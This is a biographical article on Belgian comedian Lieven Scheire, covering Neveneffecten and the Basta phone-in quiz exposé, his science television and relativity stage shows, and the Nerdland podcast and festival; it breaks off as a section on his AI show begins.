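# Lieven Scheire, from Neveneffecten comedian to Nerdland science communicator

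## From physics student to television comedian with Neveneffecten

Lieven Scheire (born 3 May 1981) is a Belgian comedian, television presenter and science communicator. Viewers in Flanders, Belgium's Dutch-speaking north, first knew him from Neveneffecten ("side effects"), a comedy quartet that made absurd sketches and mock documentaries for public television in the 2000s. He has since become one of the people Flemish programme makers call to explain physics, DNA or artificial intelligence. He also helps run Nerdland, a science podcast and festival.

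Belgium has separate broadcasters for Dutch speakers (VRT) and French speakers (RTBF). The two audiences watch largely different programmes, so someone famous in Ghent can be unknown in Liège. VRT's general channel is Eén ("One"), and its second channel, Canvas, carries more demanding programmes. In those years VRT relied on an outside production company, Woestijnvis ("desert fish"), for much of its comedy. Woestijnvis made the daily magazine programme *Man bijt hond* ("Man bites dog"), the talk show *De laatste show* and Neveneffecten's own television series.

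### Physics, pubs and an unfinished degree

Scheire comes from Wachtebeke, a village near Ghent. As a teenager he hesitated between physics and film. He told Narkunaite, in *An Interview with Lieven Scheire*, that physics was his easiest subject at school and that a Belgian film director had advised him to study it first, because he could still become a director after studying physics but could not switch the other way. He enrolled at Ghent University. Stand-up was still fairly new in Flanders in the early 2000s, and he began performing it in pubs as a student. In 2002 he won the Lunatic Stand-up Comedy Award.

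Scheire had no firm plan to leave physics. In *Hetty Helsmoortel and Lieven Scheire*, an interview with Hilte (2025), he recalled deciding to wait and see whether physics or comedy would produce an interesting opening first. Comedy did so in the final year of his master's, when Woestijnvis offered Neveneffecten a trial contract, and he put his studies on hold to give television a chance.

Writers have since given conflicting accounts of his qualifications. Some say he dropped out, while Narkunaite introduces him as "a physicist", calls him "Mr Scheire" for most of the article and ends with "Dr Scheire". His own account is the best guide. In it, he puts his studies "on hold" in the last year and never mentions going back, which after two decades differs little from dropping out. He studied physics to an advanced level but, as far as anyone has documented, did not complete the master's degree.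 His only doctorate is the honorary one that the University of Antwerp gave him and his colleague Hetty Helsmoortel in March 2025. Helsmoortel also has an ordinary PhD, for cancer research. Scheire told Hilte that the two of them were "certainly not saying" that the two kinds of doctorate are the same.

### Bunnies, a motorway and a prime-time slot

Neveneffecten began as a duo of Scheire and his cousin Jonas Geirnaert, who was studying animation in Ghent. For their first television appearance, on *Man bijt hond*, they dressed as giant bunnies and beat up a large teddy bear. The audience disliked it, but one viewer, Koen De Poorter, liked the sketch enough to get in touch and soon became the third member.

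In 2003 the three won the jury prize at a student cabaret festival in Groningen, in the Netherlands. Cabaret, in the Dutch and Flemish sense, is theatre comedy with sketches and monologues. Jelle De Beule, who had been their stage technician and by the group's own account an extremely bad one, joined as the fourth member a year later. Their shows grew longer, from fifteen minutes in 2002 to half an hour in 2003 with *Coherentie voor Beginners* ("Coherence for Beginners") and a full evening in 2004 with *Zinloos Geweldig*, which toured Flanders and the Netherlands. The latter title plays on the Dutch phrase for senseless violence and means roughly "senselessly great". In May 2004 Geirnaert won a jury prize at Cannes for an animated short, *Flatlife*.

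The group had aimed for television from the start. In 2005 Canvas broadcast the first series of *Neveneffecten*, a parody of National Geographic-style documentaries. Its episode titles referred to the life of the "Kommomaan", the search for the source of the E40, as if the motorway were a river, and the truth about 6 December, the feast of Saint Nicholas, whose name the makers spelled with a dollar sign. In 2006 the four made *Willy's en Marjetten* with the comedian Bart De Pauw, which gave them their first prime-time slot on Eén. They wrote five more episodes of *Neveneffecten* in 2007, bringing the total to thirteen.

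Scheire told Hilte that he appeared on screen in those years purely as a comedian, with no scientific angle. The mock documentaries imitated the style of popular science but explained things that do not exist. He kept his interest in real science off screen, emailing physics facts to other people at Woestijnvis, until *De laatste show* asked him to take on the physics part of a new science item.

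### Basta

The group's best-known work is *Basta* ("enough"), six 52-minute episodes that Eén broadcast from 10 January to 14 February 2011. The four investigated targets that infuriate ordinary people, then took ridiculous revenge on them. According to a synopsis in the INPUT archive of work shown at an international conference of public television makers, the average market share was above 40 per cent. The synopsis is promotional, but the political reaction makes a very large audience easy to believe.

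The first episode targeted the press. For about a year, Neveneffecten and Woestijnvis had sent invented stories to Flemish newsrooms to see whether journalists would check a source before printing what it sent them. Some of the stories were sent under the name of Data Driven, a research centre that did not exist. Several media outlets published some of the stories. The trick only partly succeeded, however, because the hoax came to light in June 2010, seven months before the broadcast, and Woestijnvis had to admit that it was preparing a programme.

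The second episode, on 17 January, had far larger consequences. At night the commercial channels VTM and 2BE filled their schedules with phone-in quizzes produced by Endemol Belgium. A presenter urged viewers to ring a premium number, at two euros a call, and solve a seemingly easy puzzle for money. Stroobants (2011), in *Belgium*, put the yearly proceeds of such programmes in the country at an estimated 12 million euros. Some puzzles asked for words, and the solutions could be compounds as unlikely as "aalbeswesp" ("redcurrant wasp"). Others showed a sum, but ordinary addition gave the wrong answer because the producers calculated the total with a secret set of rules, the "key".

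*Basta* investigated this from inside and outside. Maxime De Winne, an actor and drama teacher, got a job as a presenter and kept it for four months while secretly recording conversations with the management. He also planted a microphone in the production office. Meanwhile, a mathematician, Gaetan De Weert, tried to reconstruct the key. Alan Hope reported in Flanders Today (2011), an English-language weekly, that De Weert wrote a computer program that broke it, then phoned in with the correct answer and was told on air that it was wrong.

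With the key, the team could also check the producers' arithmetic, which was wrong in about one puzzle in six. Even a caller who had guessed the secret rules could therefore lose because the producers had miscalculated. According to Hope, the undercover work also revealed that producers swapped the envelopes that held the solutions, set questions with several "correct" answers, and kept a blacklist of people who were good at the game.

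Within 24 hours the heads of the two channels announced that they were dropping the quizzes. According to Stroobants, they also filed complaints against *Basta*, accusing it of one-sidedness and even of lying, for instance by suggesting that minors could take part. The rules did bar anyone under eighteen, but a member of parliament soon asked how this was enforced over the telephone. De Winne publicly apologised for having cheated hundreds of people while in the job.

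Eight days after the broadcast, the justice committee of the Belgian parliament's lower house dealt with ten questions from seven members about the games. The verbatim minutes are in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Compte rendu intégral* (2011). The Christian Democrat Raf Terwingen thanked the programme's makers; he had raised the same abuses in 2009, when hardly anyone was interested. The socialist Bruno Tobback said that "vier pipo's" (four clowns), to whom he apologised in case they were watching, had spent three months proving a swindle that the Gaming Commission, the regulator, had long had the power to investigate. Carl Devlies, the state secretary responsible for gambling, called the programme particularly well made and credited it with the sudden interest in the subject.

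Others had uncovered the fraud before *Basta* did. Sarah Smeyers, who chaired the session, cited a report in the newspaper *De Morgen* that the Gaming Commission had cracked the key in early 2010 and advised six ministers to abolish the arithmetic games. Devlies confirmed that he had received a very negative evaluation in March 2010. He said that he had stricter rules ready a month later, but that the government then fell and they could not be adopted for half a year. Terwingen thought the programme had been lucky with its timing, since a somewhat later broadcast would have come after the new decree. The consumer institute OIVO had also found, in a 2010 study quoted in a bill in the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, that the games amounted to misleading commercial practices of a kind the law already forbade.

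The officials and researchers lacked an audience. Their findings had been in reports for most of a year while the quizzes ran every night, and one hour of television on a Monday evening ended the quizzes on both channels. Devlies still preferred regulation to a ban, with advance approval of every question and an end to secret keys. In July 2012 the Flemish parliament went further and banned call-in prize shows. By then, as Lefever noted in *Amended Flemish Broadcasting Act Prohibits Call-In Prize Shows* (2012), the Flemish channels had long since stopped showing them. In French-speaking Belgium, where few people would have seen *Basta*, RTL continued its own games after the scandal.

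A gentler stunt became the best known abroad. To subject the mobile phone company Mobistar to the kind of customer service it gave, the four hid in a steel shipping container and had a truck drop it in front of the company's gates at five in the morning. Friedersdorf's *Revenge Of The Consumer* (2011) quotes the writer Cory Doctorow's account of what followed. Some 2,000 employees were due at work, the container blocked the car park, and calls to the helpline number on its side went to the comedians inside. They put Mobistar's staff on hold, played them dreadful music and cut them off.

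Other items took the same approach. The group founded a bank with 150 euros and paid all of it to the chief executive as a bonus. The bank then went bankrupt and asked the Belgian state for 20 billion. The group also held parties with invented artists to see whether SABAM, the society that collects music royalties, would still send a bill. It did, and it refunded the money only after a formal complaint. For a barbecue, the group introduced viewers to a calf named Willy and let them vote on whether he should live. Afterwards they told the guests that they had eaten him. Willy was in fact unharmed, but the stunt made the guests feel guilty, as the group had intended.

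De Beule explained the thinking behind this in *Belgium has Europe's worst customer service!* (2011). He said Belgians mumble about the system and then get angry in their living rooms. The group tried not to be too political and preferred to "put a little sugar on the spoon". Fourteen years later, Helsmoortel, who says she learned to use humour from Scheire, told Hilte that humour is "a good sauce" for science.

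*Basta* is therefore Scheire's first television work with the group in which a joke depends on getting the facts right. The bankrupt bank and the bunnies needed no evidence, but the quiz item required months of undercover work, a reconstructed algorithm and an error rate, all of which the makers then had to explain to a prime-time audience that wasn't expecting mathematics. It is hard to say how much of this was Scheire's doing, since the four worked under one name. De Weert did the mathematics and De Winne took the risk, so it would be a stretch to treat the episode as Scheire's personal debut in explaining things.

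There was no second series, despite the ratings. The usual explanation is that the four thought future targets would recognise them. Nobody seems to have traced this to a statement by any of them, but it fits how the programme worked. Devlies told the committee that he had given *Basta* an interview in November 2010 without knowing what programme it was for. After January 2011, few Flemish politicians or press officers would have agreed to that.

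The members went on to separate projects, and Scheire moved further into science. In June 2025 the quartet reunited on stage at the Nerdland Festival in Wachtebeke, the village where Scheire and Geirnaert were born. Laermans (2025) named the group in the headline of a VRT preview, *Experimenten, een astronaut en Neveneffecten*. After the festival, The Brussels Times described the reunion as a major draw in *Nerdland Festival 2025 attracts a record 25,000 visitors* (2025).

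## Science programmes and theatre shows

Scheire's move into science started with the physics slot on *De laatste show*. He seems to have begun in 2007, the year of the last *Neveneffecten* episodes, so he was explaining real physics on television well before *Basta*. He told Hilte that he soon noticed an audience for this that television was not serving well enough. He says he and Helsmoortel went into the field because they found it "cool and fascinating", not "for a higher social goal".

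### On television

Scheire's first science programme of his own, *Scheire en de schepping* ("Scheire and the creation"), was a comic panel game that started on 15 April 2012. He put little-known and often funny facts to four panellists, who had to work out what he was talking about. Each week a guest brought an invention, a piece of research or a discovery, and a "Google man" stood by to look things up. eris.tv's *Scheire en de Schepping* lists 37 episodes in four series, the last of which ended in October 2021. A press release on British Comedy Guide's *The Wonderful World of Lieven Scheire* claims a 50 per cent market share for "some episodes", but the figure is promotional and the episodes aren't identified, so it is a poor guide to the usual audience.

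Eén broadcast *De Schuur van Scheire* ("Scheire's barn"), a science magazine without the earlier panel, in ten Wednesday-evening episodes from 11 February to 15 April 2015. Knovie's *De Schuur van Scheire* lists Kurt Beheydt, Bart Van Peer and Henk Rijckaert as regulars alongside Scheire. Every episode also had a well-known guest. epguides.tv's *De schuur van Scheire* lists the weatherman Frank Deboosere and the actress Maaike Cafmeyer among the guests.

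In 2018, *Team Scheire* shifted the focus to people with practical problems. The format resembled the BBC's *The Big Life Fix*, in which inventors build devices for people with particular needs. Hundreds of people applied for the first series. Scheire and his team chose sixteen and assigned two to each of eight makers.

One of the sixteen was Monique Van den Abbeel, who had been blind since she was eleven and wanted to take photographs without help. Microsoft's *She wanted to take photos. He wanted to understand movies in English* follows her case from the start. She already photographed her son by listening for his voice and judging his distance, but he then had to pick out the good pictures. Scheire called this "our moonshot case" and recalled that the staff understood the need but did not know how to begin solving it.

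The job went to Katrien De Graeve, a largely self-taught programmer at Microsoft in Belgium. Microsoft already had an app, Seeing AI, that describes people, objects and text aloud to blind users. She contacted Saqib Shaikh, who had helped create it, about a version for a single user, and colleagues joined the project at a company hackathon in April 2018.

Their prototype used sounds and vibrations to convey what a sighted photographer checks at a glance. It could recognise 1,500 objects without an internet connection and spoke their names and positions in the frame. The phone vibrated if Van den Abbeel held it crooked. The prototype also warned her when somebody's eyes were closed, and a tone already available in Seeing AI indicated whether there was enough light. The team also trained the software to recognise Dinky, a miniature horse that was learning to be her guide animal. When she pointed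 the phone at the horse during a test, she heard "Dinky is to the left".

De Graeve's other case went less smoothly. A seventeen-year-old with a visual impairment of the brain could not read the Dutch subtitles on English-language films. She wrote software that recognised the subtitles and read them aloud through a bone-conduction headset, so that he could still hear the film. The first prototype did not work well enough, and it took months to make a usable one. He caught up on *The Big Bang Theory*, his family's favourite series, but didn't like it. His mother was content with that, because he had previously thought he was missing a lot.

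A later series used the same approach. Dhuru (2020), in *Transformative TV*, described a portable stage throne for a rock guitarist with a degenerative spinal condition, and a 3D-printed tray holder, fitted to a scan of the user's arm, for a catering manager born without a left hand. Dhuru was writing for Materialise, whose staff made both devices, just as Microsoft was writing about its own employee. Neither company had much reason to discuss devices that went unused. Scheire hosted and the makers did the engineering, though he pursued the technical side elsewhere. For an extra episode of *Moules de Geek*, an earlier podcast of his, he and Beheydt visited one maker to discuss in more detail the farm vehicle she had built for a participant, according to Rephonic's *Moules de Geek*.

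From 27 October 2022, Scheire and Frances Lefebure presented the six episodes of *Ons DNA* ("Our DNA") on VTM, one of the two commercial channels whose phone-in quizzes *Basta* had ended. According to MySeries' *Ons DNA*, they tested the DNA of volunteers and Flemish celebrities to find out, for instance, whether genes determine if a person likes coriander. They also used single DNA samples to help people searching for a relative. TheTVDB's *Ons DNA* also lists the revival of extinct animals among the subjects.

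### A twelve-metre rocket in a ten-metre space

In the theatre, Scheire could spend much longer on one idea. *The Wonderful World of Lieven Scheire*, which he performed in English, is about special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time for observers who move at a steady speed relative to each other. Bennett (2015) reported that the audience laughed when Scheire announced the subject, though he was serious. He had a whiteboard with algebra and Greek letters, and he asked the audience to work out how much time slows down near the speed of light.

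Scheire opened a London performance with about twenty minutes of ordinary stand-up on Belgium, the European Union and cycling in the city, according to BroadwayWorld's *THE WONDERFUL WORLD OF LIEVEN SCHEIRE, Soho Theatre, May 12 2016* (2016). He then moved on to the Lorentz transformations, the equations that convert one observer's measurements of distance and time into another's. He told the audience that the maths was easy but the result was hard to picture, so he placed them in thought experiments with rockets and barns.

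One of these made a pilot of Caveney (2015), in *Lieven Scheire*, a reviewer with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers. The imaginary rocket was 12 metres long, and Scheire explained how it could fit for a moment into a space of 10 metres. The effect behind this is length contraction: an object that moves past an observer measures shorter, along its direction of travel, than the same object at rest. The rule is

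length in flight = length at rest × √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the speed of the object and c the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. In city traffic the square root is so close to 1 that nobody could notice the difference. A 12-metre bus at 30 kilometres an hour shrinks by less than the width of a large atomic nucleus.

Caveney does not give the rocket's speed, but it can be calculated from the two lengths. The rocket shrinks from 12 metres to 10, so √(1 − v²/c²) must equal 10/12, or 0.833. Squaring that gives 0.694, so v²/c² is 0.306 and v is about 0.55 times the speed of light, or some 166,000 kilometres per second. Time on the rocket slows by the same factor, so a clock there counts 10 seconds while clocks in the barn count 12.

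A teenager can do the calculation up to this point, but the pilot's view is harder to explain. Special relativity treats steady motion as relative, so the pilot can regard the rocket as standing still while the barn rushes towards it. In that view, the barn contracts from 10 metres to 8.3 and the rocket keeps its full 12, so the rocket seems too long to fit.

Physicists call this puzzle the pole in the barn, and Styer (2015) gives it its own section in *Space and Time in Special Relativity*. A rocket fits in a barn if its nose and tail are both inside at the same time, but observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Suppose the barn has a door at each end, and a farmer shuts both for an instant, simultaneously by the barn's clocks, just when the rocket is inside. By the pilot's clocks, the far door shuts and reopens first, as the nose reaches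 it. The near door shuts about 22 billionths of a second later, and in that time the barn has moved the missing 3.7 metres along the rocket. The farmer and the pilot agree that neither door touched the rocket and disagree only about whether the doors shut together.

That last step is the hardest, and the reviews don't make clear how far Scheire took his audience through it. BroadwayWorld mentions "contracting barns" as well as shrinking rockets, so he evidently presented both points of view. Bennett felt that spectators mostly had to take the conclusions at face value, above all in a second thought experiment, about a supersonic fly, and noted that Scheire skipped the origins of the theory. An hour that begins with twenty minutes of jokes probably can't do much more. But his method is clear enough. He gives the audience a formula, has them do the sum, and then seats someone in the rocket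 so that the answer becomes a situation they can argue with.

### Edinburgh, 2015

Scheire had tried out English-language science comedy before he took the show to the Edinburgh Festival Fringe. On 30 August 2013 he performed at the first stand-up night at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN counted almost 10,000 webcast viewers, its largest online audience since the announcement of the Higgs boson. His publicity describes him as the headliner, but CERN lists him alongside two other visiting acts, a host and six of its own people. Chortle's preview, *High-energy humour* (2013), presents him in much the same way. He also spoke in London, Oxford and Cambridge for Pint of Science, which hosts talks by researchers in pubs.

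In August 2015 he performed in the afternoons at the Edinburgh Fringe, in the Gilded Balloon's small Wee Room, although he was used to theatres of a thousand seats at home. VRT NWS's *Lieven Scheire scores at the Edinburgh fringe* reported sell-out crowds every day, an interview with the BBC and a place on the front page of *The Scotsman*. *The Times* called him "the funny science guy from Belgium".

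VRT NWS also spoke of "glowing reviews", which is somewhat exaggerated. It quoted *The Herald*, whose critic found Scheire engaging and funny when he strayed from his subject but thought the routine hard to tell from "a well-above-average conference presentation". Bennett, too, considered it a lecture, "stronger on being 'interesting' than being 'hilarious'", though he also thought that whoever books the Royal Institution's Christmas lectures should take notice. Ajderian (2015), in *Fringe Comedy Reviews*, gave it three stars, praising the practised ease of the explanation but finding the humour "wedged in". In the same review, Ajderian gave another science show, *Festival of the Spoken Nerd*, four stars for balancing comedy and science better. In Voice's *The Wonderful Life of Lieven Scheire*, a reviewer who had hated physics at school felt back in the classroom, but noticed a boy in the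 front row eagerly doing the sums. Caveney was the warmest, giving the show four stars and calling it one of the most original comedy shows of the festival.

The critics' star ratings varied more than their opinions. Nearly all of them thought Scheire explained well and was good company. Their doubts were about how he combined comedy and physics, since the jokes came between the explanations and seldom arose from them. That is a fair complaint about a show in the comedy section of a festival with 3,000 acts, but it matters less to someone who bought a ticket to understand relativity.

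The run led to more British dates, including Belfast in February 2016, according to NI Science Festival's *The Wonderful World of Lieven Scheire* (2016), and the Soho Theatre in London that May. Scheire also did some research for *QI*, the BBC's quiz about obscure facts, whose researchers are called "elves". According to his own site, he has been a guest on the elves' podcast, *No Such Thing As A Fish*, three times. On Dutch television, he was a weekly guest on *Proefkonijnen* ("Guinea pigs"), and in March 2020 he interviewed the astronomer Kees de Jager at home on the island of Texel for the programme *De Kennis van Nu*.

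### Interesting all the time

During the Edinburgh run, Scheire set out a half-serious theory of why science needed comedians. In *Revenge of the nerds*, Scheire (2015) recalled that showmen once filled fairground tents with electrical sparks, and he blamed the scientific method for ending the fun. Researchers train themselves not to be swept along by the spectacular, because it might bias their results, and he thought this discipline had carried over into the way they talk to everyone else. The theory is thin as history, but it does separate doing research from presenting it, two jobs that scientists easily confuse. Detachment protects an experiment but does nothing for an audience. He was glad that science was becoming "more than merely interesting" and turning into entertainment, and he credited Brian Cox and Tim Minchin, among others. Minchin, a musical comedian, also came first when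 Scheire (2016) picked his favourite comedy clips in *'Ed Byrne made me up my comedy game'*.

Ten years later he had nearly reversed the order. "You don't have to be funny all the time, but interesting all the time", he told Hilte, and said he now tries to say many interesting things with an occasional joke in between. He said the presenters of the popular science channels he follows on YouTube are not necessarily funny but are all strong storytellers. This approach is close to what Bennett had described in 2015 as the show's weakness. Scheire didn't link the change to his reviews, and years of full theatres in Flanders may have had more to do with it.

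Scheire still values stand-up as training. In an interview with What's On, he called it the "altitude training" of public speaking, because the crowd either laughs or doesn't and the performer has no excuses. He said it teaches comedians to notice when an audience's attention slips.

Scheire advises researchers to imagine they are in a pub with friends. He told Hilte that people tell stories best there because they are at ease, have not memorised a text and naturally stress the spectacular parts. He had noticed this in science communication competitions too, where candidates often do better in the question round than in their rehearsed talk. The risk is that speakers leave out qualifications when they talk this way. Helsmoortel said that academics write in with nuances and terms the two have left out, and sometimes with corrections, which the two always act on.

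The subject of Scheire's second science show, *DNA*, suits a pub conversation better than relativity does because everyone has a stake in it. The page for the show, Lieven Scheire's *DNA*, consists largely of questions about whether readers would want to know everything their genes can reveal, who else may read those genes (their doctor, the police, the chef of their favourite restaurant), and whether they would clone their dog or choose their child's eye colour, or let other people do so. Scheire argues that these choices are coming and that people need some knowledge of genetics to make them. He performed the show in English in Ostend on 20 June 2022 (De Grote Post's *DNA*), four months before *Ons DNA* began on VTM.

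## Nerdland, its podcast and its festival

Scheire and a group of colleagues make a podcast, books, children's shows and a festival about science and technology under the name Nerdland. The podcast is older than the festival and was running by April 2018, when nexxworks' *The coolest science festival in Belgium (and possibly in the universe)* (2018) announced a live recording on the same bill as Scheire's new genetics show.

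The main series is called *Nerdland Maandoverzicht* ("monthly overview"). Each month, Scheire and a changing panel discuss science and technology news. The August 2020 episode featured Scheire, Hetty Helsmoortel, Jeroen Baert, Peter Berx, Natha Kerkhofs, Stephanie Dehennin, Marian Verhelst and Els Aerts (Nerdland, 2020). Scheire, Baert, Berx and Kerkhofs also appeared in the January 2026 episode, along with the science journalist Toon Verlinden and Kurt Beheydt from *De Schuur van Scheire*. Baert also has his own theatre show about AI.

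### Two and a half hours of news

The January 2026 episode illustrates the podcast's format. Nerdland (2026) lists 36 timestamped news items for an episode lasting a little under two hours and twenty minutes. The first was about a drone that collects whale snot for clues to the animals' health. Later items covered Roman cement, a vaccine that people could drink in beer, and rats that had learned to shoot in the video game *Doom*.

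Items averaged less than four minutes, but the panel spent about eight minutes each on how many glaciers will survive the century and on a parasitic ant that gets workers to kill their own queen. A crew change on the International Space Station took 51 seconds. A block called "Silicon Valley News" began with Mark Zuckerberg giving up on the metaverse and continued with seven robot stories. One of these, the "eye-roll headline of the month", was about a humanoid robot, controlled by ChatGPT, that shot at a person. Scheire was making fun of news coverage, as he had fifteen years earlier when *Basta* fed invented stories to newsrooms.

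The last item before the announcements was labelled "RECALL", which suggests that the panel was returning to something from an earlier episode. It was about whether the DNA of chimpanzees differs from that of humans by 2 per cent or by 14. Both figures are in circulation because the lower one counts single letters that differ where the two genomes can be lined up, while the higher one also includes stretches that cannot be lined up.

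The announcements filled about the last eight minutes. Ticket sales for the next children's show had opened that day, almost a year ahead. The panel also mentioned festival tickets, books, calendars, sweaters, woolly hats, a series called Nerdland Talks and Scheire's British tour, and then the sponsor, Ray & Jules. The parts of Nerdland depend on each other, because the podcast builds an audience each month to which Nerdland can advertise everything else it sells.

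Some episodes are built around a guest. In April 2021 the Irish comedian Dara Ó Briain offered on Twitter to appear on any podcast in "a far foreign country" that would have him. The Nerdland panel eagerly accepted, and ten days later six of them recorded a special with him in English over Zoom. Nerdland (2021) divides the conversation, which lasted just under an hour, into twenty timed topics. Ó Briain, a keen stargazer, complained about Starlink satellites interfering with observations and talked about being invited to bid for the first seat on Blue Origin's New Shepard rocket. The conversation also touched on Helsmoortel's ongoing application to become an astronaut with the European Space Agency.

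About six minutes covered mathematics, including the Sylow theorems, results in the algebra of symmetry whose proof is 24 pages long. The show notes link to further reading on many of the topics. They also include a request for tips, feedback and corrections from listeners, and contact details for companies interested in sponsorship.

Other specials have covered a single subject. In January 2021, just after Belgium had started vaccinating against Covid-19, Scheire, Baert and Helsmoortel discussed vaccines for nearly two hours with Isabel Leroux-Roels and Ruben Mersch, according to the episode description (Nerdland, 2021). A second podcast, Nerdland Makertalk, was about people who build things. In its *13 Team Scheire Special Episode 1 Anthony & Lynn (Discord recording)* (2020), Scheire and his co-presenters talked to two makers about the first episode of *Team Scheire*'s second series, in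 which one of the makers worked on a less stressful operating theatre.

### Who listens

Ó Briain called Nerdland "Belgium's premier science podcast" after his visit. In May 2026, Apple Podcasts ranked it first among science podcasts in Belgium, ahead of one from the newspaper *De Standaard* and American programmes such as *Radiolab*. It was first again in June, followed by a podcast from the Universiteit van Vlaanderen. In the Netherlands, where people also speak Dutch, it ranked 24th in November 2025, down from 17th, according to PodcastAI's *Apple Podcasts*.

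These ranks cover one category on one app. Nerdland is ahead of its Belgian competitors there, but the ranks don't measure how many people listen. Its lower rank in the Netherlands may mean that part of its appeal is that Flemish listeners already know the voices from television.

Scheire also reaches people who wouldn't listen to two hours of science news. Every Tuesday he presents *Nerdland Weekoverzicht* ("weekly overview") on Maarten and Dorothee's morning show on Qmusic, a commercial radio station. Rephonic also lists it as a weekly podcast. One episode was about a robotic Nike shoe that helps push the wearer forward.

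The books are mostly for children. The first *Doeboek voor Kleine Nerds* ("activity book for little nerds") came out in June 2020, and three more followed within two years. Later titles covered dinosaurs, space travel and chemistry, and there is also a tear-off calendar. Scheire and Helsmoortel also present a family show, *Nerdland voor Kleine Nerds*, in the Lotto Arena in Antwerp during the Christmas holidays. Lotto Arena's *Nerdland Voor Kleine Nerds 2025* recommends the show for ages eight and up and advertises experiments and surprise guests. Beat Tickets' *Nerdland voor Kleine Nerds 2026* announces two performances on 29 December 2026, with interpreters for deaf and hard-of-hearing visitors.

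### Helsmoortel's festival

The idea for the festival came from Helsmoortel. Before her PhD she studied molecular biology and spent some time at drama school. In the last year of her PhD she won several science communication competitions, which helped her get a screen test for the current affairs programme *De afspraak*. For a while she combined media work with postdoctoral research. She told Hilte that she then noticed the popular science projects gave her the most energy and made them her job.

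On her first visit to a British science festival, Helsmoortel felt that she was "coming home". Belgium was good at both festivals and science, so she wondered why nobody there had combined them. She and Verlinden set up Sound of Science, an open-air festival that was inspired by the one in Cheltenham, England, and ran from 2018 to 2021. nexxworks, a company involved in the festival, counted 90 acts on the first programme, including a live dissection of a human brain and bouncy castles for adults.

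Helsmoortel wanted visitors to see the doubt and dead ends in science as well as its cheerful side. "Science is messy", she said in the same interview. For the forerunner, she invited Petra De Sutter to discuss the ethics of designing embryos, and a small pop-up version of Ghent University's museum showed how research really proceeds.

Publicity for Nerdland varies in whom it credits as founder. Amazon Music's *The Now* calls Scheire "the face and founder" of Nerdland, while Docville's *Science Talkies* calls Helsmoortel its co-founder. Scheire has the stronger claim to the podcast, which he presents and which Apple lists under his name. Helsmoortel deserves more credit for the festival, because she had the idea and had already organised a festival before.

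### Five editions at Puyenbroeck

The first Nerdland Festival took place one weekend in early June 2022 at Puyenbroeck, a provincial park in Wachtebeke. Belga News Agency's *First "Nerdland Festival" in Belgium expects 10,000 science enthusiasts* described two hundred acts on ten stages. The programme included Valerie Trouet, an expert on reading the past from tree rings, and a doctor who would answer the question of whether a man has a normal penis.

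The festival's second edition, from 26 to 28 May 2023, drew "as many as 20,000 paying visitors", according to VUB, the Dutch-speaking university in Brussels. VUB's robotics researchers and visitors linked 334 small light-responsive robots, setting a world record for the longest such chain. At the stand of the life sciences institute VIB, children could make their own DNA visible and take it home. More than 700 children visited the stand, according to VIB's *Nerdland Festival 2023* (2023).

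Scheire called the third edition, in May 2024, "the festival I would have wanted to go to as a child". Belga News Agency's *Nerdland Festival showcases the science of gaming, music and film* mentions an interactive crime scene, a show on how special effects work, and a preview of Elly McCausland's course on Taylor Swift and English literature at Ghent University.

In 2025 the festival added a fourth day, Whit Monday, and ran from 6 to 9 June. The organiser Laurien Troch told The Brussels Times that a record 25,000 people had come, which she attributed to the extra day. The attendance figures are consistent with her explanation. If both totals were counted in the same way, average daily attendance did not rise, since it was about 6,700 in 2023, when 20,000 people came over three days, and 6,250 in 2025. Visitors in 2025 could see the Neveneffecten reunion and ask the Belgian astronaut Raphaël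 Liégeois questions about space.

The fifth edition ran from 22 to 25 May 2026. VUB announced a talk by the mathematician Ann Dooms on wavelets, functions that help find patterns at different scales in complicated data and are used in medical scans and image compression. Visitors could also steer a robot dog, control a game with the electrical signals in their muscles, or lift a weight while a system scored the strain on their back.

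There is no reliable attendance figure for 2026. DEME's *Nerdland 2026* (2026), a thank-you note to volunteers, mentions many enthusiastic visitors to the company's stand in "tropical heat" but gives no attendance count. Jan De Nul's *Nerdland Festival Wachtebeke* gives 20,000 visitors over four days without specifying the year, and this may be a rounded figure from an earlier edition.

### Mistakes and money

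Belga News Agency reported that experts always monitored scientific accuracy at the first festival. Many researchers also present their own work, which is a more tangible safeguard. In 2024, for instance, Lander Van Tricht of VUB spoke about melting glaciers and the water supplies that depend on them. Such talks avoid the errors presenters make when retelling a press release, though researchers are not neutral judges of how much their own results matter.

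The podcast is harder to get right, because no panel of six can be expert in whale viruses, Roman cement and the origins of the Black Death. Scheire told Hilte that he and Helsmoortel always name the researchers or companies behind a story and involve them as much as possible. They also depend on listeners and academics who write in with corrections. Such checks work only if somebody notices the mistake and reports it, usually after the episode is out.

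Scheire warned that anyone who talks about science in the media will get feedback, "some of which can be quite nasty", and said he had often seen it discourage people from continuing.

Part of the money comes from selling tickets, books and clothing to the public. The podcast also has sponsors, including Oystershell, a pharmaceutical laboratory best known for its lice treatments. Oystershell's *Oops… we did it again!* announces that the company sponsored the hundredth episode, after backing an earlier one, and that it talks in the episode about what drives it. The announcement also invites job applications and promises the first ten applicants a book, co-written by the company's chief executive, about how everyday things are made.

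The festival also gives companies a chance to recruit engineers, since it draws thousands of people who spend a weekend on science for fun. Jan De Nul, a construction company that lays cables and builds wind turbines at sea, took part in the festival's Talent Stage and describes the event as a place for "students and employers". DEME, which also builds offshore wind farms, let visitors try a dumper simulator.

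This matters for the podcast because the panel discusses companies as news and also takes money from companies. In January 2026 the news and the sponsorship were easy to tell apart because the sponsor had its own labelled slot after the news and announcements. A sponsor that explains its motives and research during an episode becomes more like part of the programme, and listeners have to remember that it is paying.

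### A degree for general merit

The University of Antwerp chose Scheire and Helsmoortel for its 2025 honorary degree for General Merit, citing the "enthusiastic and well-reasoned way" in which they make science accessible to a wide audience. It set the ceremony for 20 March, and its magazine published Hilte's interview two weeks before. The magazine pointed to the podcast, the festival and their theatre shows, and stressed that the two work closely with researchers and give them a voice.

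Both first asked whether they were too young. Helsmoortel said the typical honorary doctor is a lot older and has a long research career behind them. Scheire had half expected criticism, but none had reached him by the time of the interview. Some academics had written to congratulate him and say he deserved the doctorate.

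## The artificial intelligence show and his public views on AI

Scheire told Narkunaite that around 2021 he noticed how good computers were becoming at recognising patterns and felt this would be the "next big thing". He expected the public to have questions and worries, so he made artificial intelligence the subject of his third science show, after relativity and genetics.

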